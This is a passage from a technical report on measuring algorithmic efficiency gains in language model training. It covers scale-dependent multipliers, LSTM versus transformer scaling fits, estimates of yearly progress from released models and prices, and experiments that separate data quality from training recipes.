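Multiplying the 7.9x gain by other papers' estimates of 2x for mixtures of experts, 3x for better data and 1.6x for better tokenizers gives 76x. This is far below the 22,000x that Ho and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023, so Gundlach and colleagues looked for gains that are small in small models and grow with compute.

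The main candidate was the change from LSTMs to transformers. A long short-term memory network, or LSTM, was the standard language model before the transformer. It reads one token at a time and keeps what it has read in a memory of fixed size. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and two kinds of transformer at a range of sizes, with learning rates tuned separately for each architecture. They then fitted L = 1.9 + A × C^(−α) to the best losses:

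| Recipe | A | α |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM with one layer | 39.7 | 0.067 |
| Transformer with older components | 74.9 | 0.089 |
| Modern transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 |

On these fits, the older transformer trained with 10^16 FLOP matches an LSTM trained with 14 times as much. At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which Gundlach and colleagues use as the 2023 budget, the factor is about 1,400. They report 1,309x, and rounding in the published exponents can explain the difference. Their figure is the product of 352x from the change of architecture and 3.7x from a better split of compute between parameters and data.

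The paper attributes a gain of 1,309x to changes whose benefit depends on scale and 2.6x to changes whose benefit it considers constant. These multiply to a total of 3,360x, compared with 6,930x in the paper's first version. Because the gains multiply, shares of the total are calculated on logarithms, and the scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the progress (log 1,309 / log 3,360). The total is a product of separate estimates, and the paper's own experiments showed that such a product can be too high.

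They treat the two transformers as having the same exponent, and the difference between 0.089 and 0.093 is too small to matter within the experiments. But if it is real, the modern transformer's advantage grows by 1.11x with every tenfold increase in compute, so it doubles between 10^15 and 10^22 FLOP.

### Splitting compute between parameters and data

The 3.7x comes from a calculation. Kaplan and colleagues' scaling rule spent most of any extra compute on a larger model:

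N = 3.6 × 10^(−6) × C^0.73

D = 4.6 × 10^4 × C^0.27

Hoffmann and colleagues' formula gives the loss for any N and D, so it can compare this split with the best one. At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP the results are

| Split | Parameters | Tokens | Reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 50 billion | 43 billion | 0.526 |
| Best split on Hoffmann and colleagues' formula | 5.8 billion | 373 billion | 0.431 |

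Reducible loss falls as C^(−0.154) along the best split, so the multiplier is (0.526/0.431)^(1/0.154), or about 3.7. (The usual 20 tokens per parameter would need about 11% more compute than the formula's best split.)

This multiplier does not follow a simple power of compute. It falls from about 1.5x at 10^17 FLOP to about 1.1x at 10^18 and 1x near 6 × 10^18, where the two splits coincide, and then rises. Researchers who compared the splits only at the first two budgets would have seen a shrinking gain and missed the later rise.

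Developers also did not follow the old rule exactly. At Gopher's budget of 5 × 10^23 FLOP, the rule recommends a model with about 720 billion parameters. Nobody built that model, but switching from it to the best split between parameters and training data would give a multiplier of 13x. Gopher had 280 billion parameters, so by the same formula its multiplier was only 3.9x.

### The choice of reference recipe

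When gains depend on scale, the rate of progress also depends on the reference recipe. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of mixture-of-experts transformers that differ only in training compute, which grows every year. The multiplier rises by 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at 2x relative to dense transformers.

Under the fitted exponents, a tenfold increase in compute multiplies the modern transformer's advantage over the LSTM by about 2.4, so training compute that grows about 3.5x a year raises that advantage by 63% a year. Nobody in this example invents anything after the first year, so the later models are further ahead of LSTMs only because LSTMs make poorer use of additional compute.

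The growth rate of zero assumes that a mixture of experts has a constant 2x advantage over a dense model. But *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* reports that the advantage measured by the developers of the Ling models grows as a power of compute. If that holds for large models, the series would show some growth against dense transformers too, even without any new invention. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that newer ways to scale the number of experts may be scale-dependent, but these fall outside the period they studied.

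### How far the LSTM result can be trusted

The transformers in the scaling experiments had at most 29 million parameters and trained on 40 tokens per parameter, so by the 6ND rule the largest run took about 2 × 10^17 FLOP. The 2023 budget is 65,000 times larger. The extrapolation for the LSTM is much longer, because the 1,309x figure compares the transformer with an LSTM trained with about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, more than 100 million times the compute of the largest LSTM run.

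Gundlach and colleagues tested how much an error in the exponents would matter by changing the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents by 25% in each direction. When they kept the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485x to 35,860x. When they kept the coefficient A fixed instead, it ranged from 17x to 2,160,000x, but this overstates the uncertainty because it also changes the measured losses. In every case, most of the gain still came from the change of architecture and the better split of compute, so the share of the gain that depends on scale is better supported than the total.

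The LSTM baseline may also be too weak. It had only one layer because Gundlach and colleagues found that two layers did worse at every size they tested, but a larger LSTM might benefit from more layers, as larger transformers do. Its training passed error signals back through only 32 tokens, which makes it harder to learn from earlier text. On the other hand, all models trained on sequences of only 128 tokens, which probably held back the transformer, since it is especially good at using long contexts. There is little research on how to scale LSTMs, and Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that more thorough tuning could narrow the gap.

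*xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compares transformers with xLSTMs, modern descendants of the LSTM, at larger scale. The study trained 672 models with up to 7 billion parameters, using between 2.8 × 10^18 and 8.5 × 10^22 FLOP. At 22 tokens per parameter, the exponents were 0.050 for the transformers and 0.047 for the xLSTMs. These exponents aren't comparable with the 0.093 and 0.067 above because the fits include no term for irreducible loss. The xLSTMs needed less compute to reach the same loss across the whole range.

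A model with a fixed-size memory therefore doesn't have to scale badly. But the xLSTM alternates its memory layers with feed-forward networks, as a transformer does, and benefits from decades of later research, so Gundlach and colleagues' result could still be right for the LSTMs developers had in 2012. The gain would then be over that old recipe as a whole, and attention might account for only part of it.

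The experiments also held the training data fixed, so they can't show whether better data changes the exponents.

### Compute-dependent and compute-independent advances

Sanderson and colleagues earlier proposed a similar distinction. They call an advance compute-independent if it gives similar gains at low and high compute, and compute-dependent if it has little effect or even hurts performance at low compute but helps a lot at high compute.

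They put the transformer in the compute-dependent group and estimate its multiplier at 20x to 50x, based on the translation tests in the original transformer paper. The smaller transformer needed 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP to match or beat an earlier system that used 7.7 × 10^19, a ratio of 23. The larger one needed 2.3 × 10^19 to match a group of models that used 1.2 × 10^21, a ratio of 52. The two ratios have different baselines, so they don't show that the gain grew with compute.

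Sanderson and colleagues rely on a study of speech models in which LSTMs were more efficient than transformers at small scale. In Gundlach and colleagues' tests on text, the modern transformer was already several times more efficient than the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP. The two groups agree that the transformer's advantage grows with scale, but disagree about whether transformers are less efficient than LSTMs at small scale.

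Their own experiments are limited. Techniques they had classed as compute-dependent made a small model worse and only matched the baseline in a larger one. This is consistent with a gain that grows with scale, but it would also occur if the techniques never became useful. In his summary, *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, co-author Josephson (2025) gives a model size of about 165 million parameters and acknowledges that the classification depends partly on published accounts. He suggests, as a rough judgement, that compute-dependent advances make up perhaps 99% of the historical gain.

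The compute-dependent category also mixes different effects. It includes multi-query attention, which stores less information about earlier tokens, because large models run short of memory. Yet Josephson gives its training multiplier as 1x. A change can be valuable because it makes a large model practical to run, even if it doesn't change any scaling exponent.

### What changes the exponent

Most earlier studies found that architecture and optimisers hardly affect exponents. Gundlach and colleagues cite Hestness and colleagues (2017), who found the same data exponent for LSTMs and another recurrent architecture, and for Adam and SGD. Bansal and colleagues (2022) found little difference between several translation architectures, including a hybrid of LSTM and transformer. These studies measured how loss falls with data, but a compute multiplier also depends on how loss falls with model size.

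Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, offer a theory of why exponents might be fixed. They divide the reducible loss of a large, well-trained model into three parts:

- One part falls as D^(−1/3). It comes from softmax, the function that turns a model's scores into probabilities, because the gradients weaken as the predictions become more certain.
- Another falls as 1/width, because the model has to store more features than it has dimensions, and they interfere with one another.
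- The last falls as 1/depth, because the layers make similar corrections whose errors average out.

The number of parameters, N, is about 12 × width² × depth. If width and depth grow in proportion, each is proportional to N^(1/3), so the parts of the loss that depend on model size fall as N^(−1/3). With the best split of compute C between model size N and training data D, both N and D are proportional to C^(1/2), and the reducible loss falls as C^(−1/6).

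On this theory, a better recipe usually changes only the coefficient, so its multiplier is (a/b)^6 at every scale. Lowering the coefficient by 10% gives a multiplier of (1/0.9)^6, or about 1.9x.

The evidence is not precise enough to rule out small differences in exponents. Liu and Gore note that two fits to the Chinchilla data gave data exponents of 0.28 and 0.37, and consider both close to one third. But exponents that differ by a few percent can greatly change a multiplier over six orders of magnitude. Liu and Gore also present their work as a position paper and allow that new designs could have better exponents.

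Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, claim to have found two. One is model growth. Training starts with a shallower model, and between half and four-fifths of the way through, the software copies its middle layers to make it deeper. The other is a "boundary operator", which at certain points rescales the running vector that passes through the network and adds back an early version of it:

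h ← Norm(h) + α × e

Here h is the running vector, e is the output of the first few layers, and α sets how much of e to add. Without this step, h gets larger with depth, so each later layer changes it by a smaller fraction.

The boundary operator's multiplier over a standard transformer rose from 1.12x at 10^18 FLOP to 1.25x at 10^20. When combined with model growth, it rose from 1.30x to 1.55x. The second rise corresponds, by the formula for f(C), to an exponent only about 4% higher than the standard transformer's. Chen and colleagues think the gain grows because larger models are deeper and waste more of their depth. In line with this, the boundary operator's multiplier stopped growing when they made models wider but not deeper.

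They then trained a model with 7.4 billion parameters on 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP, eight times the largest budget in the fit. Its loss was 0.03 below the forecast. The run is a good test of the new recipe's curve, but they apparently did not train a standard transformer at the same budget, so the 1.8x multiplier they report for that budget also depends on a fitted curve that the run did not test. Their projection of 2.7x at 10^25 FLOP is even less certain.

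Optimisers may affect exponents too. AdamW averages gradients over a fixed number of recent steps. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues, 2026) proposes ADANA, which lengthens the average during training so that it covers about an eighth of the steps so far. In models of up to 2.6 billion parameters, ADANA's multiplier over AdamW rose with scale to about 1.4x. Muon's advantage shrank with scale, as Wen and colleagues had also found.

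How ADANA's gain changes with scale depends on κ, a setting that controls how strongly the long average affects each update. The gain grew with scale at κ = 0.85 and shrank at κ = 0.75. The experiments also used batches of only 65,536 tokens, which may have favoured ADANA. Ferbach and colleagues have early signs that the gain extends to larger batches, but they say confirming this needs more experiments.

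Qiu and colleagues' tests of Muon showed that tuning can create or hide a difference in exponents. When Chen and colleagues used the standard transformer's settings for the model with the boundary operator, its exponent gain disappeared, so they tuned each architecture separately and fitted a rule for how its learning rate should change with size.

### A practical rule

Suppose a team measures the multiplier at five compute budgets, spaced evenly over a factor of 100, and each measurement has an independent error of 10%. The estimated growth per tenfold increase in compute then has an error of about 6%. Chen and colleagues' multiplier grew by about 9% per tenfold increase, which would be hard to distinguish from noise in such a test. If each measurement had an error of 3%, the error in the growth would be about 2%, and the same trend would be clear.

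With errors of 10%, the predicted multiplier is uncertain by about 13% at ten times the largest budget, 19% at 100 times and 38% at 100,000 times. These figures assume that the trend continues unchanged. That assumption can fail badly, as the comparison of Kaplan and colleagues' split with the best one shows, so a test at larger scale is more useful than additional small runs.

A reasonable procedure is:

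1. Train both recipes at five or more budgets that span at least a factor of 100. Tune each recipe separately, including the rule that sets its learning rate at larger sizes.
2. Fit both curves with the same irreducible loss, and repeat the fit with other plausible values.
3. Train both recipes once more at about ten times the largest budget, and leave these two runs out of the fit. If the measured multiplier differs from the forecast by more than the expected error, don't extrapolate.
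4. Extrapolate by another factor of 10 at most for a single figure. Beyond that, give a range that includes a constant multiplier.

The third step can take a lot of compute. For a final run of 10^25 FLOP, a pair of test runs at 10^24 takes 20% of the final run's compute, which is more than a 1.1x multiplier would save. A pair at 10^23 takes only 2%, but developers must then extrapolate the result to a run a hundred times larger. They can reasonably accept the greater uncertainty for a change that is easy to reverse, but less so for an architecture they can't replace halfway through training.

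When publishing the result, researchers should identify the reference recipe and report both exponents, the irreducible loss, the range of budgets, and the multiplier at a stated amount of the old recipe's compute. For Chen and colleagues' model growth, the multipliers over a separately tuned standard transformer would be 1.30x at 10^18 FLOP and 1.55x at 10^20 FLOP. The 1.8x figure at 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP would be marked as a partly tested forecast, and the 2.7x figure at 10^25 FLOP as an extrapolation.

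## Estimating how fast efficiency improves each year

Researchers can compare two recipes in an experiment, but developers change many things every year and keep most of the changes secret. To estimate a yearly rate for the whole field, researchers therefore study existing models. They collect each model's release date, training compute and score, and fit a formula that predicts the score from the date and compute. If newer models score higher than older ones at equal compute, the researchers attribute the difference to better methods.

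The efficiency gain is therefore a remainder, the improvement that extra compute doesn't explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists estimate productivity growth, which they take to be the rise in output that increased inputs don't explain. The remainder also includes errors from inaccurate compute figures and flawed benchmarks.

### Adding time to the scaling law

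The most widely used estimate comes from Ho and colleagues. They collected more than 400 language models with results on three standard collections of text, two of them from Wikipedia. Their method requires each model's loss, publication date, number of parameters and number of training tokens, which they had for 231 models dating from 2012 to 2023. The main fit uses at most three models per paper, because models from one paper tend to share methods.

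They started from Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law and left out the irreducible loss, which their data could not pin down. Both remaining terms then shrink with time:

L = (A/N^α) × e^(−u × t) + (B/D^β) × e^(−v × t)

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and u and v describe how fast better methods reduce the two terms. After t years, the second term is as small as it would have been with e^(v × t/β) times as much data under the old methods. Setting this factor to 2 gives the time in which better methods are worth a doubling of the data:

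T_D = ln 2 × β/v

The doubling time for parameters, T_N, is ln 2 × α/u. Compute is proportional to N × D, so the two rates add up:

1/T = 1/T_N + 1/T_D

Suppose β = 0.04 and v = 0.028. Then T_D is 0.99 years, or about 12 months. If T_N is 24 months, 1/T = 1/24 + 1/12 = 1/8, so the compute needed to reach a given loss halves every 8 months.

Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the formula and tested each on models left out of the fit. Their preferred version gives a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. At that rate, efficiency improves 2^(12/8.4) = 2.7x a year, usually rounded to 3x, with an interval of 1.8x to 6.3x. Pooling the ten best versions gives a halving time of 7.8 months, with a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months.

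The total of 22,000x is an extrapolation of this trend from 2014 to 2023, and it is very sensitive to the halving time. A halving time of exactly 8.4 months gives 7,400x over nine years, while the two ends of the interval give 190x and 17 million x. No comparison in the data shows a gain of even 10,000x, partly because nobody trained the early recipes with enough compute to allow such a comparison.

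The formula also assumes that a gain is the same size at every scale. When Ho and colleagues added a term for the transformer, they estimated a multiplier of 6.6x at 10^22 FLOP, far below the 352x that Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated from their scaling experiments.

Newer models usually have both better methods and more compute, which also makes it hard to tell how much each contributed. Ho and colleagues checked whether the rate of improvement changed over time and found a pronounced change only when they split the data at the start of 2017. Splits at other years between 2016 and 2020 showed little difference, but this is weak evidence either way because the data are too sparse to reveal a modest change.

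### Labs with different recipes in the same year

The formula assumes that all labs are equally efficient at any given date. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows how this assumption can distort the result when labs choose their compute or data based on how good their methods are.

Suppose two labs release models with the same loss in the same year. One used a good recipe and 100 billion tokens, and the other used a poor recipe and 400 billion. A fit that ignores the difference in recipes will show no benefit from four times as much data. Because it underestimates the effect of data, it attributes too much of the long-run fall in loss to the passage of time and overestimates the rate of progress.

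The estimated rate can also be too low if the labs with the best recipes train on the most data, because the fit then attributes gains from the recipes to the data. Whitfill finds both errors plausible. Large companies may have both more data and better engineers, but a company with better methods may not need to scale up to stay ahead.

To see how large the error could be, Whitfill took the real dates and dataset sizes from Ho and colleagues' data and simulated losses with a true efficiency gain of 45% a year. The fit gave 93% a year when the correlation between data and recipe quality was −0.5, and 16.5% when it was +0.5. These figures depend on how much recipes differ between labs, which Whitfill had to assume.

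Whitfill also offers a rough argument that the published rate is too high. β is about 0.37 in experiments with a fixed recipe, but about 0.04 in Ho and colleagues' fit. The yearly rate is v/β, so replacing 0.04 with 0.37 makes the estimated rate about nine times lower. If the same held for parameters, compute requirements would halve every six years and the multiplier would be only 1.1x a year.

That correction is probably much too large. The 0.37 comes from a formula that includes an irreducible loss, and the 0.04 from one that doesn't. Leaving the term out lowers the exponent β, as in Kaplan and colleagues' fit. It should also lower v, because a given improvement is a smaller percentage of the whole loss than of the reducible part, so the ratio v/β may hardly change. Ho and colleagues report that including an irreducible loss made no practical difference to their halving times. But Whitfill's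 general argument doesn't depend on this comparison, and it applies to almost every estimate based on released models.

Anson Ho, the first author of the criticised paper, replied in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 newsletter from Epoch AI. He calls the objection potentially devastating but still thinks that efficiency improves several times over each year, because different methods give rates of that size. He also estimates an efficiency gain of 2x to 5x a year by comparing GPT-3 with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which took about as much compute to train but scores far higher on MMLU.

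The agreement between methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of them use similar data and share the problem Whitfill describes. The newsletter also gives a wider interval for the 2024 estimate, 1.5x to 64x a year, based on updated data. Ho and Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that further experiments would help most.

### One scale for many benchmarks

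Loss on Wikipedia text misses much of what recent models can do, and a single benchmark is useful for only a year or two before the best models approach a perfect score. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. They fitted

score = σ(s × (P − H))

where P is the model's capability, H the benchmark's difficulty and s a measure of how sharply scores rise with capability. The function σ turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%, and a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Because many models have taken several of the benchmarks, the results overlap enough to compare models that never took the same test. On this scale GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65.

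They then related capability to training compute:

P = k × ln C + b

The slope k measures how much extra compute increases capability, and b measures the quality of the recipe. Estimating k requires models of different sizes trained with the same recipe. The researchers had enough data for three such families, each with four models: Meta's LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1. The average k is 0.168, so ten times as much compute adds 0.168 × ln 10 ≈ 0.39 to capability.

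With k fixed, each model's b can be calculated from its capability and compute. Among the most capable models at each date, b rose by 0.297 a year. Achieving the same gain with the old recipe would have taken e^(0.297/0.168) = 5.9 times as much compute, which is the headline rate of about 6x a year.

Dividing by k makes the result fragile. The LLaMA 2 models have a k of 0.20 and give 4x a year, while the LLaMA 3.1 models have a k of 0.12 and give 20x. With statistical error included, the three families span 1x to 50x. Ho and colleagues have no explanation for the low value from LLaMA 3.1. Their other analyses of the same collection of models give equally varied results:

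| Method | Yearly rate | Reported range |
|---|---|---|
| k from the Llama families, most capable models | 6x | 1x to 50x |
| k from the Llama families, models with the best recipes (highest b) | 9x | 3x to 40x |
| k from all models, most capable models | 2.7x | 1.1x to 6.5x |
| k from all models, models with the best recipes | 3.5x | 2.6x to 4.8x |
| One regression on compute and date | 20x | 7x to 40x |
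| Direct comparison of models with similar capability | 10x (median) | 2x to 400x |

The narrowest range comes from a method with a known bias. It calculates k from models of all ages, and the newer ones tend to have both more compute and better recipes. The method attributes the gains from both to compute, so it overestimates k and underestimates the efficiency rate.

The main analysis excludes models known to have learned from the outputs of stronger ones, a technique called distillation, because their training compute leaves out the compute spent on the stronger model. Including them lowers the rate only from 6x to 5x. But developers often don't disclose distillation, so some of the remaining models may have used it.

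### Frontier progress and catch-up progress

Catch-up progress is the fall in compute needed to match an earlier model's level of capability. Frontier progress is how much more compute last year's recipe would need to match this year's best model. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) raises the question of which is larger.

The frontier and catch-up measures are equal if a recipe's multiplier is the same at every scale. On the fits from Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, an LSTM needs 14 times as much compute to match an older transformer trained with 10^16 FLOP, so the frontier measure is 14x. The same transformer recipe needs one-seventh as much compute to match an LSTM trained with 10^16 FLOP, so the catch-up measure is 7x.

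Catch-up can also be faster because later developers know that a result is possible, may know how the first developer achieved it, and can train on the earlier model's outputs. It is easier to measure because both models exist, whereas measuring frontier progress requires estimating how an old recipe would have performed at a scale nobody tried.

In 2025, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI risk, measured catch-up directly. For each of twelve score levels on an index of ten benchmarks, the researcher tracked the least compute any model had used to reach that level and fitted a line to the decline. The models date from March 2023 to September 2025. The median rate of decline is 16x a year, and an average weighted towards levels with more record-setting models is 57x, often rounded to 60x. Epoch AI lists the researcher's overall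 judgement, which takes other evidence into account, as 20x a year with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x.

A critic objected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, drove the result. Many people believe that their developers used enormous amounts of compute to make up for less efficient methods. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same score level as Grok 3 about a week later with far less estimated compute, a difference too large to attribute to a week of progress in the field.

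The researcher then repeated the analysis without the two models. The average fell from 57x to 44x and the median stayed at 16x, so the critic withdrew the claim that these models were the main cause. But the estimates for individual score levels range from 2x to 30,000x a year, and the highest stays above 3,000x even without Grok 3, so inefficient starting models can't be the only problem. Some lines are based on only two or three models, so an error in one compute estimate can change them greatly.

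Newer models may also look more efficient than they are because developers train them with popular benchmarks in mind, or because they use more compute to answer each question. Alibaba's Qwen models show the second effect. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and, in its reasoning mode, outperformed it with roughly a tenth of the training compute, which implies an efficiency gain of about 40x a year. But it wrote so many more tokens per answer that it cost more to use. The two base models, without the reasoning mode, scored about the same, so the saving in training compute was still real.

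### How a wasteful first model changes the rate

An example shows how much the starting model matters. Suppose the best available recipe becomes exactly 3x more efficient each year. The first model to reach some score uses 10^26 FLOP, although the best recipe at the time would have needed only 2 × 10^25. Later, a more efficient developer reaches the same score with the best recipe available by then.

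| Time until the second model | Compute of the second model (FLOP) | Fall in compute | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.8 × 10^25 | 5.5x | 730 million x |
| 6 months | 1.2 × 10^25 | 8.7x | 75x |
| 1 year | 6.7 × 10^24 | 15x | 15x |
| 2 years | 2.2 × 10^24 | 45x | 6.7x |
| 4 years | 2.5 × 10^23 | 405x | 4.5x |

If the first model used w times more compute than necessary and the second follows t years later, the measured yearly rate is 3 × w^(1/t). The same waste therefore inflates the rate more when the interval is shorter. If the first model had used 2 × 10^25 FLOP, every row would show 3x.

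GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and matched it with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Ho and colleagues warn that a careless calculation would compound this fivefold gain over 12 months, giving an annual efficiency gain of 5^12, or about 244 million-fold.

The estimate also depends on the chosen score level. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that estimates based on one fixed target can vary about tenfold with the benchmark and the level. Older methods can reach an easy target with a little more compute, which makes newer methods look unimportant. They may need enormously more compute to reach a hard target, so better methods seem to explain nearly all the progress.

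### What prices reveal

Prices offer another way to estimate the rate, without any figures for training compute. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, calculated what it cost to run each model on a benchmark by multiplying the tokens it used by the lowest available price. This matters for reasoning models, which can be cheap per token but use many tokens. The researchers then fitted

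ln(price) = β₀ + β₁ × ln(score/(1 − score)) + β₂ × t

where β₂ gives the yearly change in price at an equal score. The largest dataset, for a test of graduate-level science questions called GPQA Diamond, has 138 prices for 93 models.

Between April 2024 and November 2025, the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year among models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. Cheaper hardware, better methods and smaller profit margins all contributed. To isolate the effect of better methods, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models, which any company can host, so competition should keep their margins low. They then divided the fall in price by the improvement in hardware.

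*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) estimates that efficiency on GPQA Diamond improved 3.22x a year, after removing hardware gains of about 1.3x a year. This implies that the price of open-weight models with equal scores fell about 4.2x a year, since 3.22 × 1.3 ≈ 4.2.

This rate is for using models, and it can differ greatly from the rate for training them, for instance when developers train smaller models on more tokens. The 3x also includes gains from software that makes better use of the same chips. The rate depends strongly on how well the models score. Before any adjustment for hardware or margins, prices fell 31x a year for the group of models that scored highest on GPQA Diamond and 1.7x a year for the group that scored lowest.

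### Choosing a rate

| Estimate | Yearly rate | Period | Held equal | Frontier or catch-up | Training or use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, text loss | 2.7x (1.8x to 6.3x) | 2012 to 2023 | Loss on three text collections | Average over many models | Pretraining | Assumes equally good recipes at all labs |
| Ho and colleagues, Rosetta Stone | 6x (1x to 50x) | 2023 to 2025 | Capability score from 38 benchmarks | Frontier | Training, mostly pretraining | k comes from 12 Llama models |
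| MIRI researcher | 16x (median) or 57x (weighted average) | 2023 to 2025 | Score on an index of ten benchmarks | Catch-up | Training, mostly pretraining | Few models per score level |
| Gundlach and colleagues, prices | About 3x | 2024 to 2025 | Score on one benchmark at a time | Catch-up | Use | Mixes algorithms with better use of chips |
| Ho's best guess in the Epoch AI newsletter | 10x (2x to 50x) | Current rate as of February 2026 | General capability | Not separated | All training, including post-training | Personal judgement |

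The rates differ partly because they cover different periods and stages of training. Ho and colleagues' estimate of 2.7x a year covers only pretraining up to 2023, before reasoning models. The later estimates capture some of the gains from post-training, but developers publish too little about its compute to measure them properly. All the training estimates also count better data as an efficiency gain. Even so, Ho finds 10x a year hard to explain, because it implies a millionfold gain over the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Some of that gain may come from using scale-dependent methods at increasingly large scales.

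Recent work has mostly reused these figures. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, from October 2026, compares the 8.4-month halving time with the price-based rate and with a 9-month halving time for image recognition. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page, which collects the organisation's work on the subject, has entries up to September 2026, but the latest one on the overall rate is Ho's newsletter from February.

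For pretraining loss, 3x a year is still the natural starting point. For the capabilities of the best models at a fixed compute budget, the Rosetta Stone estimate of 6x fits better, though its range is too wide to rule out 3x or 10x. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) mentions the 6x estimate but uses 3x when it multiplies hardware gains, investment and efficiency (1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25, rounded down to 10x a year). With 6x the product would be 22.5x, and after three years the two unrounded forecasts of effective compute would differ by a factor of 8.

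The catch-up rate is the right one for estimating how soon others can reproduce an existing capability with less compute. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on government control of advanced AI, uses a range of 3x to 60x a year. It warns that rules based on a training-compute threshold stop working once developers can train dangerous models below it. At 3x a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls 100-fold in 4.2 years. The same drop takes 1.7 years at 16x and 1.1 years at 60x.

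The higher rates suit the first year after a model's release better than several years in a row. Part of the early fall in compute may come from eliminating waste in the first model, and later developers can't save that compute again. Anyone extrapolating over a longer period should use a rate measured over a similar number of years and check whether the starting model was efficient for its time.

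## Separating architecture from data and post-training

Yearly rates estimated from released models combine the gains from better architectures and optimisers with those from better data and post-training.

"Better data" can refer to several changes. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) distinguishes three: more data of the same kind, data that shows the same skills at a higher standard, and data on skills the old dataset lacked. For example, filtering out poor web pages raises the standard, while recordings of experts building spreadsheets step by step may teach a new skill.

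### Training every recipe on every dataset

An experiment can separate data from the training recipe by training every recipe on every dataset. In the smallest case there are two of each. The entries below are compute multipliers over the old recipe on the old dataset, with invented numbers:

| | Old dataset | New dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Old recipe | 1x | 3x |
| New recipe | 2x | 6x |

The new dataset gives a 3x gain with either recipe, so the gains from the dataset and the recipe are independent. If the last entry were 9x, the dataset would give 3x with the old recipe and 4.5x with the new one, so it would have no single multiplier.

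AI podcast host Dwarkesh Patel and his co-author Han published a much larger grid in September 2026, using seven model recipes and seven public text collections to represent the years 2019 to 2025. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo 2. The oldest dataset, OpenWebText, has only about 9 billion tokens, from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest, UltraFineWeb, draws on far more of the web and keeps pages that a classifier predicts will improve a model.

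Patel and Han trained models at five budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP, all with the same tokenizer and context length. At each budget they varied the model size to find the best split between parameters and tokens. They scored the models on OLMES, which combines ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice, and read the multipliers off curves of score against compute.

At 10^19 FLOP, better data gave a compute multiplier of 12.0x (about 3.6 doublings), and better recipes gave 3.7x (about 1.9 doublings). Per year, the gains were 1.51x from data and 1.24x from recipes.

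To test whether the gains were independent, Patel and Han took all 49 combinations at 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP and fitted

score = average + recipe effect + data effect

This explained 88% of the variance in the scores. The other 12% includes both interactions and noise, which can't be separated because each combination was trained only once.

The two multipliers still can't be multiplied together. Their product is 44x, but switching both the recipe and the data from their 2019 to their 2025 versions gave a gain of only 1.57x a year, or about 15x over six years. Even when the effects on the score add up, the compute multipliers can be multiplied only if every combination of recipe and data gains the same number of points from each tenfold increase in compute, which evidently wasn't the case here.

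### Whether data matters as much for large models

Patel and Han suspect that their small models exaggerate the value of clean data. A small model has little capacity to spare for poor text, while a large one can learn something from it. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a long training run has to repeat it dozens of times. Frontier developers train on up to 100 times more tokens per parameter than Hoffmann and colleagues recommend, which increases the repetition.

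Other experiments support the suspicion. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) compares unfiltered web text with several filtered versions of it. At low compute the unfiltered text gave the worst loss, but with a large enough model and enough training steps it gave the best. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), which ranks documents by their similarity to benchmark questions, the best share of documents to keep grew with compute. On one collection it followed

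best share (%) = 0.006 × C^0.14

which gives about 3% at 10^19 FLOP and 10% at 10^23. On another collection, the share grew as C^0.25 and reached 30% at 10^23 FLOP. A filter tuned at Patel and Han's largest budget would therefore discard too much text for a frontier run, though some filtering would still help at 10^23 FLOP.

Small experiments can imitate a large run's shortage of data. Suppose the final run will use 10 trillion tokens, 5% of them from a 100-billion-token collection of textbooks, so the model will see each textbook five times. A trial run on 10 billion tokens would draw only 500 million from the same collection and repeat nothing. If researchers cut the collection to 100 million tokens for the trial, the small model also sees each textbook five times. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes this kind of subsampling. Beam's developers test every change to data or recipe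 on a series of increasingly large models, and report that these tests revealed interactions between the two. The near-independence in Patel and Han's grid therefore may not hold for large runs.

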